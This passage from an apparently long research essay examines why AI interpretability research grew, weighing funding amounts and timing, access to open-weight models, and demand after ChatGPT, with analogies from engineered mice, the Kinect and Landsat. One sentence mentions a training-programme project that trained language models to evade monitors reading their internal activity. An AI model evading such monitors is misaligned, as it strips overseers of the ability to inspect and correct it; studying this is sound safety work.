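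They found contagion in only one of the three forms they tested. Doctors were influenced by how much of the drug their contacts had prescribed, and the effect was clearest among doctors who did not think of themselves as opinion leaders. Whether contacts had adopted the drug, or had prescribed it in the previous month, made no detectable difference. One significant result out of three is weaker evidence than a single planned test would have been, although the result held up under many changes to the analysis. MSI (2013), a marketing research institute, describes another study of a new drug in the same three cities, which found that doctors learned from colleagues about risks and benefits and also felt pressure to conform. *Social Contagion in New Product Trial and Repeat* found that peers influenced both whether doctors tried a risky drug and whether they continued to prescribe it.

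The drugs may explain some of the difference. Tetracycline closely resembled familiar antibiotics, and doctors could see within days whether it worked. The antiviral drug was for long-term use against a potentially fatal disease, and little was known about how it compared with the alternatives, so doctors had more reason to consult experienced colleagues. Choosing a research field is also a risky decision with slow feedback, which makes contagion plausible in interpretability. But Iyengar and colleagues could detect contagion only because they knew who was in contact with whom and which outside influences had reached each person, and yearly totals of papers include neither kind of information.

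Even detailed records of this kind leave a problem, because people do not choose their contacts at random. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because both have recently been injured. Both then gain weight because of their injuries, so it looks as if one influenced the other. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed that, in general, observational data cannot separate influence between friends from the similarities that made them friends unless researchers make strong assumptions or have measured the relevant traits. Two students who take up interpretability together may have persuaded each other, or they may have met because both were already worried about AI.

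### Reverse causation and anticipation

Adoption can also cause advertising. Pfizer promoted its own brand of tetracycline cautiously until January 1955, when it began to market it more aggressively, possibly because Lederle's success had alarmed its managers. If so, doctors' prescriptions caused some of the advertising.

The same reverse causation can occur with research funding, because funders look for promising fields. Suppose a field grows as in model A, universities pay its researchers' salaries, and a foundation gives the field $10,000 a year for every researcher it had the year before. Grants and researchers then grow at the same rate and are almost perfectly correlated, yet the field would lose nobody if the grants stopped. The money that reportedly came into interpretability after the results of 2023 may be a partial example.

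The problem also arises with individual recipients. The company in Iyengar and colleagues' study aimed its sales calls at doctors who already prescribed many similar drugs. The researchers therefore had to control for past prescriptions, or they would have credited the calls with adoptions that were likely anyway. Similarly, people who win grants may publish more than others partly because funders chose the strongest applicants.

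Papers that appear before grants are not reliable evidence that money only followed growth, because researchers may start work in anticipation of funding. Suppose a foundation announces in March that it will fund interpretability research from the following January. Students start projects over the summer to strengthen their applications and post the results in the autumn. The papers come before the money, but the students would have worked on something else without the programme.

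Researchers often try to avoid reverse causation by comparing people's behaviour with conditions a month or a year earlier. Iyengar and colleagues note that this can fail if people anticipate what others will do, which the researchers considered unlikely in a large network of doctors. People are more likely to anticipate in research, because a student starting a doctorate has to consider which jobs and grants will exist several years later.

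Two series can also have a common cause that affects them at different speeds. If an impressive new language model leads to more interpretability papers within six months and more grants within twelve, the papers will come first even though they did not cause the grants. Economists often use the Granger causality test, which checks whether past values of one series help predict another. Papers could pass this test as a predictor of grants in both this example and the student example without having caused them.

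The interpretability data are too coarse even for a good test of prediction. The preprint series has only six yearly totals, and a grant in January falls in the same year as a paper in December. Many papers also report work that began the year before.

An unexpected shock with an outside cause avoids both problems. If a funder collapses without warning for reasons unrelated to the field, the field's growth did not cause the loss of money, and no researchers left because they expected it. A grant programme that closes on a published date is less useful, because researchers who know when their funding will end start looking for other work early.

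## Growth set against the dates and amounts of funding

If funding drove interpretability's growth, the number of papers should have risen after funding did, with a delay for hiring and finishing projects. The field received four kinds of funding, of which only foundation grants are easy to trace, because foundations usually publish each grant's recipient and purpose. AI companies pay interpretability staff out of general budgets. Venture capital goes to start-ups that also build products, and governments have mostly paid for shared infrastructure.

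### The money and its dates

The main charitable funder is Open Philanthropy, a foundation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In October 2021 it invited proposals on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what their designers intend. *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (abergal, 2021) lists interpretability as one of four topics. Applicants could request up to $1 million over two years. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* dates the awards to April 2022 and puts their total at $14.5 million, later raised to $15.7 million. Open Philanthropy named five interpretability researchers among the recipients, including David Bau at Northeastern University and Roger Grosse at the University of Toronto.

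Open Philanthropy also made at least nine grants specifically for interpretability, worth about $6.0 million in total. The largest gave EleutherAI $2.64 million over four years so that Nora Belrose could do research and hire assistants. Harvard received $1 million to study whether language models form internal models of their users. Bau's group received $1.1 million (*Northeastern University — Large Language Model Interpretability Research*, 2024). A group led by Atticus Geiger, which also runs a mentorship programme, received $737,000 (*Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group — Interpretability Work*).

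The other five grants total only $566,000. Open Philanthropy gave Nanda $70,000 for independent research and the non-profit FAR AI $50,000. *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* records a grant of $116,000. Longterm Wiki, a site that copies the foundation's records, lists the last two as *Leap Labs — Interpretability Research* ($230,000) and *FAR.AI — AI Interpretability Research* ($100,000).

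Company funding is far larger but far less specific to interpretability. When Anthropic (2021) raised its first $124 million, it said it would develop tools to make large models more interpretable, among many other things. It had about 40 staff when it raised another $580 million, mainly for large-scale experimental infrastructure. SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) dates that round to 29 April 2022. Anthropic had raised a third round of $450 million by June 2023, according to *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Research* (2023) by Orrick, the law firm that advised on the round. Neither of the first two announcements gives an amount for interpretability.

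Goodfire is the clearest case of venture capital going into interpretability research. 01net's *Goodfire Raises $7M to Break Open the Black Box* covers its seed round, and the company described the next two rounds in *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* and *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. On 2 May 2024, Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence* announced a $9 million grant to the university from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a platform that lets academics inspect the internal computations of very large open models.

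| Date | Money | Kind | Amount | Interpretability's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Anthropic, first round | Company | $124M | Not separated |
| April 2022 | Open Philanthropy, first call | Grant | $14.5M, later $15.7M | Five recipients |
| April 2022 | Anthropic, second round | Company | $580M | Not separated |
| By June 2023 | Anthropic, third round | Company | $450M | Not separated |
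| January 2024 | Open Philanthropy to Harvard | Grant | $1.0M | Most or all |
| May 2024 | NSF to Northeastern | Government | $9M | Infrastructure |
| May 2024 | Open Philanthropy to Northeastern | Grant | $1.1M | All |
| August 2024 | Goodfire, seed round | Venture | $7M | Research and product |
| September 2024 | Open Philanthropy to Geiger's group | Grant | $0.7M | All |
| April 2025 | Goodfire, Series A | Venture | $50M | Research and product |
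| 2025 | Open Philanthropy, second call | Grant | About $40M planned | 7 of 21 research areas |
| February 2026 | Goodfire, Series B | Venture | $150M | Research and product |
| 2026 | Schmidt Sciences call | Grant | $0.3M–$1M per project | All |

The months for the Harvard and larger Northeastern grants come from Longterm Wiki's copies, *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research* and *Northeastern University — Large Language Model Interpretability Research (2024)*. Good Ventures' *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group — Interpretability Work* dates the Geiger grant, and Venture Capital Access Online's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation* (2026) dates Goodfire's latest round. The Schmidt Sciences terms come from *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*, which set a deadline of 26 May. More public money may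 come from a call, circulated by Boston University, for an operator of the US national AI research resource. It offers up to $35 million over five years and includes interpretability among several goals.

### From money to papers

Open Philanthropy's first call took about six months from announcement to awards, and the projects could then run for two years, so most of the papers it funded should have appeared between late 2022 and 2024. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) describes a quicker process, with decisions roughly two months after an application, for projects lasting six months to two years. Some of those projects could have produced papers by the end of 2025, but most would produce them in 2026 or 2027.

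Company teams can publish sooner than grant-funded researchers. Anthropic reported progress in reverse-engineering small language models within eleven months of its first funding round, although some of its staff had already done similar work at OpenAI. Infrastructure probably takes longest, because engineers have to build a platform before anyone can use it. The NSF also pays in instalments, and HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Large AI Systems* shows commitments rising from $1.6 million at the start to $6.2 million. A reasonable guess for the delay between funding and publication is one to two years for grants and less than a year for an experienced company team.

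With those delays, the yearly increases in the arXiv count line up with the money as follows.

| Year | Papers added | Money early enough to matter | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 35 | Anthropic's first round, from May | Growth mostly before money |
| 2022 | 12 | Anthropic's first round, a few early grants | Money, but little growth |
| 2023 | 44 | First call, Anthropic's second round | Growth after money |
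| 2024 | 132 | First call, Anthropic's second and third rounds, grants from 2023 | Growth after money |
| 2025 | 400 | Grants from 2024, first NSF instalments, Goodfire's early rounds | Growth after money |

The doubling in 2021 is hard to attribute to any of these sources, since only Anthropic had raised money by then, and it had that money for only part of the year. From 2023, growth came after funding, which fits the funding explanation. But this is weak evidence, because some money arrived every year and any later rise would have followed some of it.

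The amounts of funding are more informative than the order of events. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* sorted Open Philanthropy's grants by topic, mostly based on the grants' names. Technical safety grants, excluding those for evaluations, fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024. If interpretability research had depended on this funding, its growth should have slowed in 2024 and 2025, assuming the decline took one or two years to have an effect. But its growth rate rose in both years.

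However, these totals cover many topics, and interpretability may have done better than the rest. The total for separate interpretability grants with a known date rose from about $0.2 million in 2023 to $2.8 million in 2024. The decline also may not reflect a loss of interest, since Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at the foundation, wrote that a shortage of grantmaking staff had held the work back. He added that when the foundation looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. More money would not have helped much without more people able to propose good projects.

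Even the part of the funding that grew was small. If Open Philanthropy's four largest interpretability grants had all run at the same time, they would have paid out about $2.1 million a year. At an assumed cost of $100,000 per paper, that would pay for 21 papers a year, or 3% of the 2025 count. At $50,000 per paper, the share would be 6%.

Goodfire had about 29 staff in September 2025. If each of them had added two papers that year, and no two had worked on the same paper, the company would have accounted for 58 of the 400 extra papers. Some of those papers would have been written anyway, because venture-funded companies also draw people from other employers. For example, Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, had earlier founded DeepMind's interpretability team.

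The second Open Philanthropy call is large enough to have a visible effect. If a third of its planned $40 million went to the seven areas on model transparency, that money would pay for about 130 papers at the same assumed cost. Most would appear too late to be included in the 2025 count, though a few could be among the 801 submissions to the July 2026 workshop.

Funding can also lead to papers it doesn't pay for. Anthropic's investors financed the work behind the sparse autoencoder paper of October 2023, and researchers elsewhere then applied the method to models they could download. Anthropic did not pay for most of these follow-up papers, but they might not exist without that investment. If the new method also made each of them easier to produce, the same events are evidence for increasing returns. Funding totals can't show how much of the growth each explanation accounts for.

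Some of the funding was a response to the field's progress. SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calling mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable. Goodfire's $150 million round came after the year in which preprints rose 2.6-fold, so it cannot have caused that rise.

### The 37-fold gap between papers and grants

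The dataset behind the arXiv series also contains 79 itemised grants worth $764 million, which its compiler sorted by research topic where possible. Interpretability received $1.04 million of this. The compiler then multiplied each topic's funding by the average number of papers per dollar across AI safety to predict how many papers the topic would produce. Interpretability had about 37 times as many papers as predicted.

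The $1.04 million figure is far too low, because the EleutherAI grant alone was more than twice as large. If the figure were right, the gap would be strong evidence against the funding explanation. Each correction in the table below adds another source of money and recalculates the gap.

| Money counted for interpretability | Running total | Papers relative to prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset's itemised grants | $1.0M | 37 times |
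| Open Philanthropy's nine grants instead | $6.0M | 6.4 times |
| Plus $1M for each of the five recipients in the first call | $11.0M | 3.5 times |
| Plus the NSF grant | $20.0M | 1.9 times |
| Plus one year of Anthropic's interpretability staff | $40.0M | 1.0 times |

The third row assumes that all five recipients received the maximum. The last row multiplies the estimate of 40 interpretability staff at Anthropic in 2025 by $500,000 a year each, including computing, which is a guess. The table leaves out general grants to organisations that do some interpretability. For example, Open Philanthropy gave MATS $660,000 for its winter 2024–25 trainees, some of whom study interpretability, and the dataset lists training programmes under "field-building", a category with $326 million in grants.

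These corrections add missing money only to interpretability, but other safety topics also have company staff and unlisted grants. If the dataset had missed the same proportion of every topic's funding, interpretability would still be 37 times ahead. The average is also a poor standard because much of the money went to government institutes, which have aims other than publishing papers.

The gap therefore shows only that grants labelled "interpretability" were tiny compared with the number of papers. It cannot show that interpretability was unusually productive for its funding, because most of the research was funded through salaries, studentships and general budgets.

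### Who is behind the papers

The conference dataset is a more direct check because it links papers to the organisations that supported them. Its compilers searched the first page and acknowledgments of each AI safety paper for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then classified each match as a real affiliation or a passing mention.

The compilers found a link for 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 and 150 of the 954 they could retrieve from 2026. The share fell from 56% to 16%, but nine papers are too few for a reliable starting point, so the absolute numbers are more informative. Papers with no detected link accounted for about 85% of the growth, increasing by 800 while linked papers increased by 145. The compilers estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations, which would change these figures only slightly.

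Individual funders appear even less often. Authors credited Open Philanthropy in 120 of roughly 2,300 safety papers, or about 5%, and no other philanthropic funder in more than about ten. Anthropic staff wrote or co-wrote 51 of the papers. The company publishes much of its interpretability work on its own website, so its share of conference papers understates its research.

These figures cover AI safety as a whole. The compilers have not published a separate share for interpretability, but someone could calculate one from their public paper-by-paper data. The share could be higher than average, because MATS trains many interpretability researchers, or lower, because the older language-processing community works mostly in ordinary university departments. The difference could be large, since interpretability makes up 28% of the safety papers.

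Papers with no link to a safety funder also cost money to produce. Doctoral students need pay and computing as much as MATS trainees do, but the universities or general science agencies that fund them would not necessarily be on a list of safety funders. The evidence counts against the idea that the safety movement's own money produced most of the growth, but it does not rule out that growing budgets for AI research in general contributed.

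### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund was the charitable arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Between February and August 2022 it gave $18.7 million in itemised grants to AI safety work, or about $32 million by a broader estimate. FTX collapsed in November 2022, the grants stopped, and some recipients had to return money. The collapse was unrelated to interpretability and almost nobody expected it, so it meets the main conditions for a shock that can be used to test whether funding affected the field's growth.

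Interpretability probably lost little direct funding. The dataset has only $1.04 million of grants labelled as interpretability from all funders combined, so at most 6% of the Future Fund's itemised safety money can have had that label. The list is incomplete, and some general grants may also have supported interpretability. The largest known candidate is $6.6 million to Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory.

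FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had also led Anthropic's second investment round. But Anthropic had announced the round more than six months before FTX collapsed, and it raised another $450 million by the following June.

Other donors made up much of the difference. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports similar causes, raised its grants from $18.1 million in 2022 to $42.3 million in 2023, while Open Philanthropy's grants for technical safety work other than evaluations fell by $18.7 million. Together the three funders gave about $99 million in 2022 and $86 million in 2023, a decline of 13%. Not all of this money was for technical research, but the totals suggest that the collapse reduced the field's funding much less than the loss of one large donor would imply.

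Interpretability preprints then rose 1.5-fold in 2023 and 2.1-fold in 2024, faster than the 1.2-fold rise in 2022. This is some evidence that the field did not depend on the Future Fund. It is weak evidence about funding in general, because the effect of losing the fund's money would have been hard to see in the preprint counts. If the fund had kept giving at the higher estimated rate of about $64 million a year, with 6% going to interpretability, it would have paid for about 38 papers a year at $100,000 each. That is 15% of the 2024 total, well within the series' yearly swings.

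The effect of the lost grants is also hard to isolate because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX failed. The release increased interest in language models, which could have brought in more researchers than the lost grants kept out. Records of what people did after their grants stopped could help separate the two effects.

### What it costs to change a researcher's topic

The funding explanation requires that money can persuade people to study topics they would otherwise have ignored. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money this takes, using applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The agency usually lets biomedical scientists propose their own projects, but it sometimes issues a call that reserves $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Myers used software to measure how closely each call matched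 a scientist's earlier papers, giving more weight to rare shared topics. He then examined how the match, the money on offer and the expected competition affected who applied. A scientist's decision to ignore a generous call on an unfamiliar topic is evidence of how much money it would take to make them switch.

Moving a scientist's work by one standard deviation required four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). That is a modest change of direction. In an example from the online appendix, a virologist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, and the projects within about a standard deviation of the typical next step include a vaccine trial for another virus and a new method for tracking viral mutations. Writing for a general audience in *Scientist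 led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) put the cost of a 30% change in a scientist's research at about $4 million.

The funding requirement is also an expected value, so a scientist with a one-in-four chance of winning a grant would need it to be four times as large.

If redirecting an established scientist cost $1 million a year, Open Philanthropy's four largest interpretability grants would have redirected about two. But the cost is probably lower in interpretability. Biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000 per item, and biomedical researchers spend years learning specialised skills. An interpretability student needs only a downloaded model and a moderate amount of computing, and may not have a previous topic to give up. Nanda's grant for independent research was only $70,000. In its second call, Open Philanthropy invited people who had barely thought about the topics, reasoning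 that many researchers had already switched into safety work successfully.

If switching into interpretability research is easy, the funding explanation is more plausible, because small grants could move many people into the field. Easy switching supports the access and demand explanations just as much, since a free model or an interesting result might be enough to move the same people without a grant.

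Myers's work is more useful for predicting who responds to money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that similarity to past research affected applications much more than the amount of money did. Being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. If the same is true of interpretability, grants would mostly have attracted people already doing similar work, such as language-processing researchers who used probing. Some of the growth from funding would then be hard to distinguish from relabelling.

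Myers also compared scientists with equally good proposals whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated NIH budget limits. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years. In April 2022, Open Philanthropy made the awards from its first call, so if the same pattern holds, any effect on those recipients' choice of topic would fade in 2026 or 2027.

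## Growth set against model releases, to separate access from demand

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, interest in language models surged, but outside researchers could not inspect the model's internals. A closed release like this can draw outsiders into interpretability by increasing demand for the research, while an open-weight release such as GPT-2 or Llama can also do so by giving them access to a model they can study.

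Comparing closed and open releases does not completely separate access from demand. A closed release isolates demand fairly well for outsiders, but a company's own staff can study its closed models. Amodei (2025) reports in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. An open release does not isolate access, because it can also raise demand. DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download, made headlines around the world in January 2025.

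### Release dates and paper counts

The table sets some of the best-known releases beside the arXiv count.

| Year | Open-weight releases | Closed releases | arXiv papers | Ratio to previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 (in stages, February to November) | – | – | – |
| 2020 | – | GPT-3 (June) | 34 | – |
| 2021 | GPT-Neo (March), GPT-J (June) | Codex (August) | 69 | 2.0 |
| 2022 | GPT-NeoX (February), OPT (May), BLOOM (July) | ChatGPT (November) | 81 | 1.2 |
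| 2023 | Llama (February), Pythia (April), Llama 2 (July) | GPT-4 (March) | 125 | 1.5 |
| 2024 | Gemma (February), Llama 3 (April), Gemma 2 (June) | Claude 3 (March), GPT-4o (May) | 257 | 2.1 |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (January), Gemma 3 (March), Kimi K2 (July) | Claude 4 (May), GPT-5 (August) | 657 | 2.6 |
| 2026 | Kimi K2.5 (January) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | No full-year count | – |

Models released in the second half of 2026 came too late to affect any of the counts, because the latest count is of submissions to the July 2026 workshop.

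The years before ChatGPT are the best evidence on the effect of access alone. By the end of 2022, researchers had been able to download GPT-2 for three years, and several larger models were also available. Yet growth in interpretability research almost stopped in 2022, a year with three large open releases, and sped up only after ChatGPT. This suggests that access was not enough and that demand mattered.

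There are two reasons for caution. First, access also improved in 2023. GPT-2 could not follow instructions or hold a conversation, so it was poorly suited to many of the questions that people later wanted to answer. Llama 2 was a better subject because it came with a chat version. Second, the arXiv count misses early work on open models that was published only on blogs.

Release dates cannot separate the effects of access and demand after 2022 because the releases came so close together. Llama, GPT-4, Pythia and Llama 2 all came out within eight months of ChatGPT, which is about as long as it takes to plan, run and write up a project. Monthly paper counts would help little, since papers that ChatGPT inspired would appear in the same months as papers that Llama made possible.

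Conference papers take even longer. A student who started a project in December 2022 would have missed most 2023 conference deadlines, but could have submitted to NeurIPS in May and presented the paper that December. Most of the 13 conference papers labelled "mechanistic interpretability" in 2023 must therefore describe work that began before ChatGPT or Llama could have influenced it. The rise to 100 papers by 2025 came after both releases, so its timing alone can't separate their effects.

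It is also unclear how fast the field would have grown without these releases. If the arXiv count had kept rising at its 2022 rate, it would have reached 131 in 2025. At its 2021 rate, it would have reached 677, slightly more than the actual 657. Most of the growth needs a new explanation if the first projection is right, but none of it does if the second is. There are only two growth rates from before ChatGPT, so there is no good way to choose between the projections.

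Even perfect data might not split the growth cleanly between access and demand, because their effects multiply. Suppose 100 people want to do interpretability research and 40% of them have a suitable model, producing 40 projects. If interest rises to 400 people and access to 80%, there are 320 projects. Without the extra access there would have been 160, and without the extra interest 80. Better access therefore accounts for 160 of the 280 additional projects and higher demand for 240, but these add up to 400.

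### Which models the papers study

If new access drove the growth, the extra papers should mostly study newly opened models. If demand drove it, many should study models that anyone could have downloaded years earlier. The existing counts are not broken down by model, but individual papers show how the test would work.

*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeats a 2024 study of how language models choose between a fact they have learned and a contradictory statement in the text. It tests the original's two main models, GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, and adds Llama 3.1 8B to see whether the results carry over. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) relies on the Pythia models.

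OpenAI released GPT-2 small in 2019, so access cannot explain why someone published experiments on it in 2025 and not in 2020. Higher demand or better methods could explain it. Better methods would count as increasing returns if the field's own growth had produced them.

The reverse inference, from a paper's use of a model to its need for that model, is weaker. Researchers who studied Llama 3.1 might have been able to run the same experiment on an older model, but chose the newer one to satisfy reviewers. The test should therefore use papers that required the new model, such as studies of abilities that older open models lacked.

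Recent papers cite models of very different ages. *MURANO* (2026), which presents software for running interpretability experiments, cites the original reports on GPT-2, Llama 2 and Gemma 2. A review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), cites Gemma 2 and Kimi K2. Citations don't show which models researchers experimented on, but searching the full texts could. If new access drove the growth, papers on models less than a year or two old should account for most of the increase.

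Two projects listed by the training programme MATS suggest another comparison. One trained language models to evade monitors that read their internal activity, using Llama, Gemma and Qwen, which all have open weights. The other tested whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. That required only the text, so the researchers could include closed models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 3.5.

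Higher demand should increase both research that needs access to model weights and research that doesn't, while open weights should mainly increase the first. Comparing their growth would separate access from demand better than release dates do, as long as both kinds of research were equally interesting to newcomers and equally easy to publish.

### Where the new authors work

The access explanation predicts that most new authors work outside the large AI companies. The available data fit this prediction, since most of the growth in AI safety papers at the main conferences came from papers with no detected link to a safety organisation or funder.

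But demand could produce the same pattern. Students choose topics partly because they find them exciting, and Saphra and Wiegreffe quote Cornell Tech professor Sasha Rush saying in 2024 that researchers who had not yet started a doctorate were most excited about mechanistic interpretability. Nearly all of these researchers would be outsiders.

A high share of outsiders therefore does little to distinguish access from demand. Tracking when outsiders entered would be more informative. For each month, one could calculate what share of people posting their first machine learning paper wrote about interpretability. A jump in this share among academics but not company staff, soon after a major open release, would be evidence for access, while a jump in both groups after ChatGPT would be evidence for demand.

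### Interpretability of image models

Researchers could download good image classifiers by the mid-2010s, so access to these models changed little while interpretability was growing fastest. If interpretability research on image classifiers grew as quickly as research on language models, open-weight language models cannot be the main reason for the growth.

No count separates the two kinds of interpretability research, but the field's early history gives some indication. Amodei describes a first era, from 2014 to 2020, that focused on image models. Researchers found neurons that detected cars or wheels, and showed that the car detector looked for wheels at the bottom of the image. When Amodei and Olah left OpenAI to start Anthropic, they moved to language models.

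The switch was towards models that were harder to access. In 2021, anyone could study excellent image classifiers, while the most impressive language model, GPT-3, was closed. Many other researchers made the same switch, although image research had dominated machine learning until then. Saphra analysed papers from the 2020 ICML conference and found that more than three times as many cited the main computer vision conference as cited any of the leading language-processing conferences.

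This is evidence that demand influenced which models people studied, but it is weaker evidence about how many people joined the field. A small group of founders made the move, and Anthropic could train its own language models, which most later entrants could not do.

Khanbayov and Kurban have published their code, which could be used for a first count. In their data, the label "mechanistic interpretability" appeared at three of the five conferences in 2025. A breakdown by conference would show whether CVPR, a computer vision conference, was among them. The comparison should focus on image classifiers rather than image generators. Papers on diffusion models, the main type of image generator, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025, so interpretability research on them may have grown for the same reasons as research on language models.

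### Tools made by the field and tools made for it

Researchers need tools to work with open weights. In 2022, Nanda and Joseph Bloom released TransformerLens, a software library that loads an open-weight model and lets the user read or change its internal values. The 2025 reproduction study used it for all three of its models. Because interpretability researchers wrote it for others in the field, TransformerLens is a source of increasing returns, although it would be useless without models from outside the field.

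Gemma Scope is harder to classify. Google DeepMind released it in the summer of 2024 as a large collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2. The company's interpretability team designed it using methods the field had developed, which looks like increasing returns. But training so many autoencoders took far more computing than most academics had, and Google supplied it. Google's supply of computing counts as access, because an equally large field without a rich company would not have had the tool.

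If interpretability research had been a tenth of its actual size, Meta would still have released Llama, because it had other reasons for releasing it. TransformerLens might not have existed, or might have had too few users to be worth maintaining. Google might have had the computing power to build Gemma Scope but no reason to do so.

| Tool or model | Who made it, and for whom | Classification |
|---|---|---|
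| Llama | Meta, for developers and researchers in general | Access |
| Hugging Face Transformers | A company, for anyone who uses language models | Access |
| Pythia | EleutherAI, for research on how models learn | Mostly access |
| Gemma Scope | Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for outside researchers | Both |
| National Deep Inference Fabric | Northeastern University with public money, for academics | Both |
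| TransformerLens | Interpretability researchers, for the field | Increasing returns |
| pyvene | Academics who study model internals, for the field | Increasing returns |

Pythia is a borderline case among the models. EleutherAI trained it specifically so that researchers could analyse language models at different sizes and stages of training. Interpretability researchers were part of its intended audience, so a larger field gave EleutherAI more reason to build it.

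Classifying a tool does not establish how much work it saved. The 2025 reproduction study also had the original study's code, but the code was scattered across several versions and many scripts needed significant changes to run. The researchers had to reorganise it and rewrite some of it in another programming language. Shared code adds much less to productivity when it takes weeks to repair. *MURANO* appeared four years after TransformerLens with the aim of making experiments easier to reproduce, which suggests that the problem persisted.

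### What better access did in other fields

Three studies of other fields come closer to isolating the effect of access. In each, something became easier to use for reasons largely unrelated to the researchers who benefited, and a comparison group shows roughly what would have happened without the change.

#### Engineered mice

In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) studied mice genetically engineered for research. The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two of the engineering methods, Cre-lox and Onco. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), academics had to obtain costly licences and report their progress to DuPont every year. After agreements between DuPont and the NIH in 1998 and 1999, academics only had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee.

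The agreements did not cover mice made by the more common knock-out method, or mice whose mutations had arisen spontaneously. Murray and colleagues used these as the comparison group. They linked each of 2,171 mice, 130 of them covered by the agreements, to the paper that first described it. Researchers who use a mouse normally cite its original paper, so citations to that paper indicate how often they used the mouse.

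Yearly citations to the newly accessible mice were 30% higher than they would otherwise have been, after allowing two years for publication delays. The effect was 22% in the first three years and 43% later. Citations by senior authors who had never cited the mouse before rose by 38%, while those by earlier users rose by 13%, which was not statistically significant. The version published seven years later, *Of Mice and Academics* (2016), also found that better access brought in new researchers, and that it did not reduce the creation of new mice.

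Some of the extra citations may have come from scientists who switched from one kind of mouse to another. If so, the comparison overstates the increase in research as a whole. Interpretability counts may overstate growth for the same reason.

#### The Kinect

The Kinect was a motion sensor that Microsoft launched in November 2010 for its Xbox games console. Within a week, a Spanish student published software that let people connect it to ordinary computers. The Kinect cost $150, compared with $10,000 to $20,000 for earlier 3D cameras, and made much of the specialised programming unnecessary. *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories* (Furman and Teodoridis, 2020) uses it to study what happens when a cheap device does work that previously required experts.

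Furman and Teodoridis compared researchers who published on motion sensing with others who had had similar careers before the launch of the Kinect. Those who had already worked on the subject published 9% more papers than their matches after the launch. Those who took it up only after the launch published 65% more, and 36% more even excluding papers on motion sensing. Before the Kinect, about 1% of authors new to the database entered it with a paper on motion sensing. That share rose by 31% immediately after the launch and had reached 2.5 times its earlier level by 2014.

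The 65% figure probably overstates the effect. The group consists of people who later published about motion sensing, and people who go on to write many papers are more likely to write at least one on any given subject. Matching on earlier output cannot remove this bias, because it comes from later output. The figures for new authors do not depend on this grouping.

The Kinect was also a sensation, selling more than eight million units in two months. Some researchers may have taken up motion sensing because of the attention the Kinect received. Like DeepSeek's R1, the Kinect increased access and demand at the same time.

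#### Satellite images

Landsat, a US satellite programme, has photographed the Earth since 1972. From 1985 to 1995 a private operator charged $4,400 per image and prohibited buyers from sharing what they bought. When the government took the programme back, the price fell to $2,500 and scientists could share images for free. *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020) matched about 24,000 papers to the places they studied.

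Because of cloud and technical faults, some places had many good images by 1985 and others had few. Cheaper images should matter more where there were more of them to buy, so Nagaraj and colleagues compared the two groups. After 1995, papers per location rose threefold in the well-covered places relative to the others, and highly cited papers rose sixfold. Most of the overall growth came from authors at lower-ranked universities and in poorer countries.

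Landsat is unusual because access got worse before it got better. Publications grew quickly before 1985, stopped growing under the private operator and grew quickly again after 1995. Research on the Earth and the environment in general showed no similar change in 1995. The private operator had also marketed the images heavily, so demand without affordable access did not produce more papers.

#### How far the results carry over

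All three studies found that better access increased research, and those on mice and the Kinect found the largest gains among newcomers. This makes the access explanation plausible for interpretability. But researchers could already download GPT-2 in 2019, so later releases improved existing access. In contrast, DuPont's licences and Landsat's prices had left many people with no access at all.

Interpretability preprints rose 5.3-fold in two years, while the effect in the mouse case was much smaller and took several years to build up. The Landsat effect was larger, at threefold, but it compares one group of places with another, so it does not measure the growth of a whole field. If these cases are a guide, better access could account for a substantial part of interpretability's growth but probably not all of it.

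### Evidence of demand

There is less clean evidence on demand than on access to models, because no one introduced demand for only one group of researchers. Most of the evidence is either statements by people who wanted more interpretability research or choices that also depended on other things.

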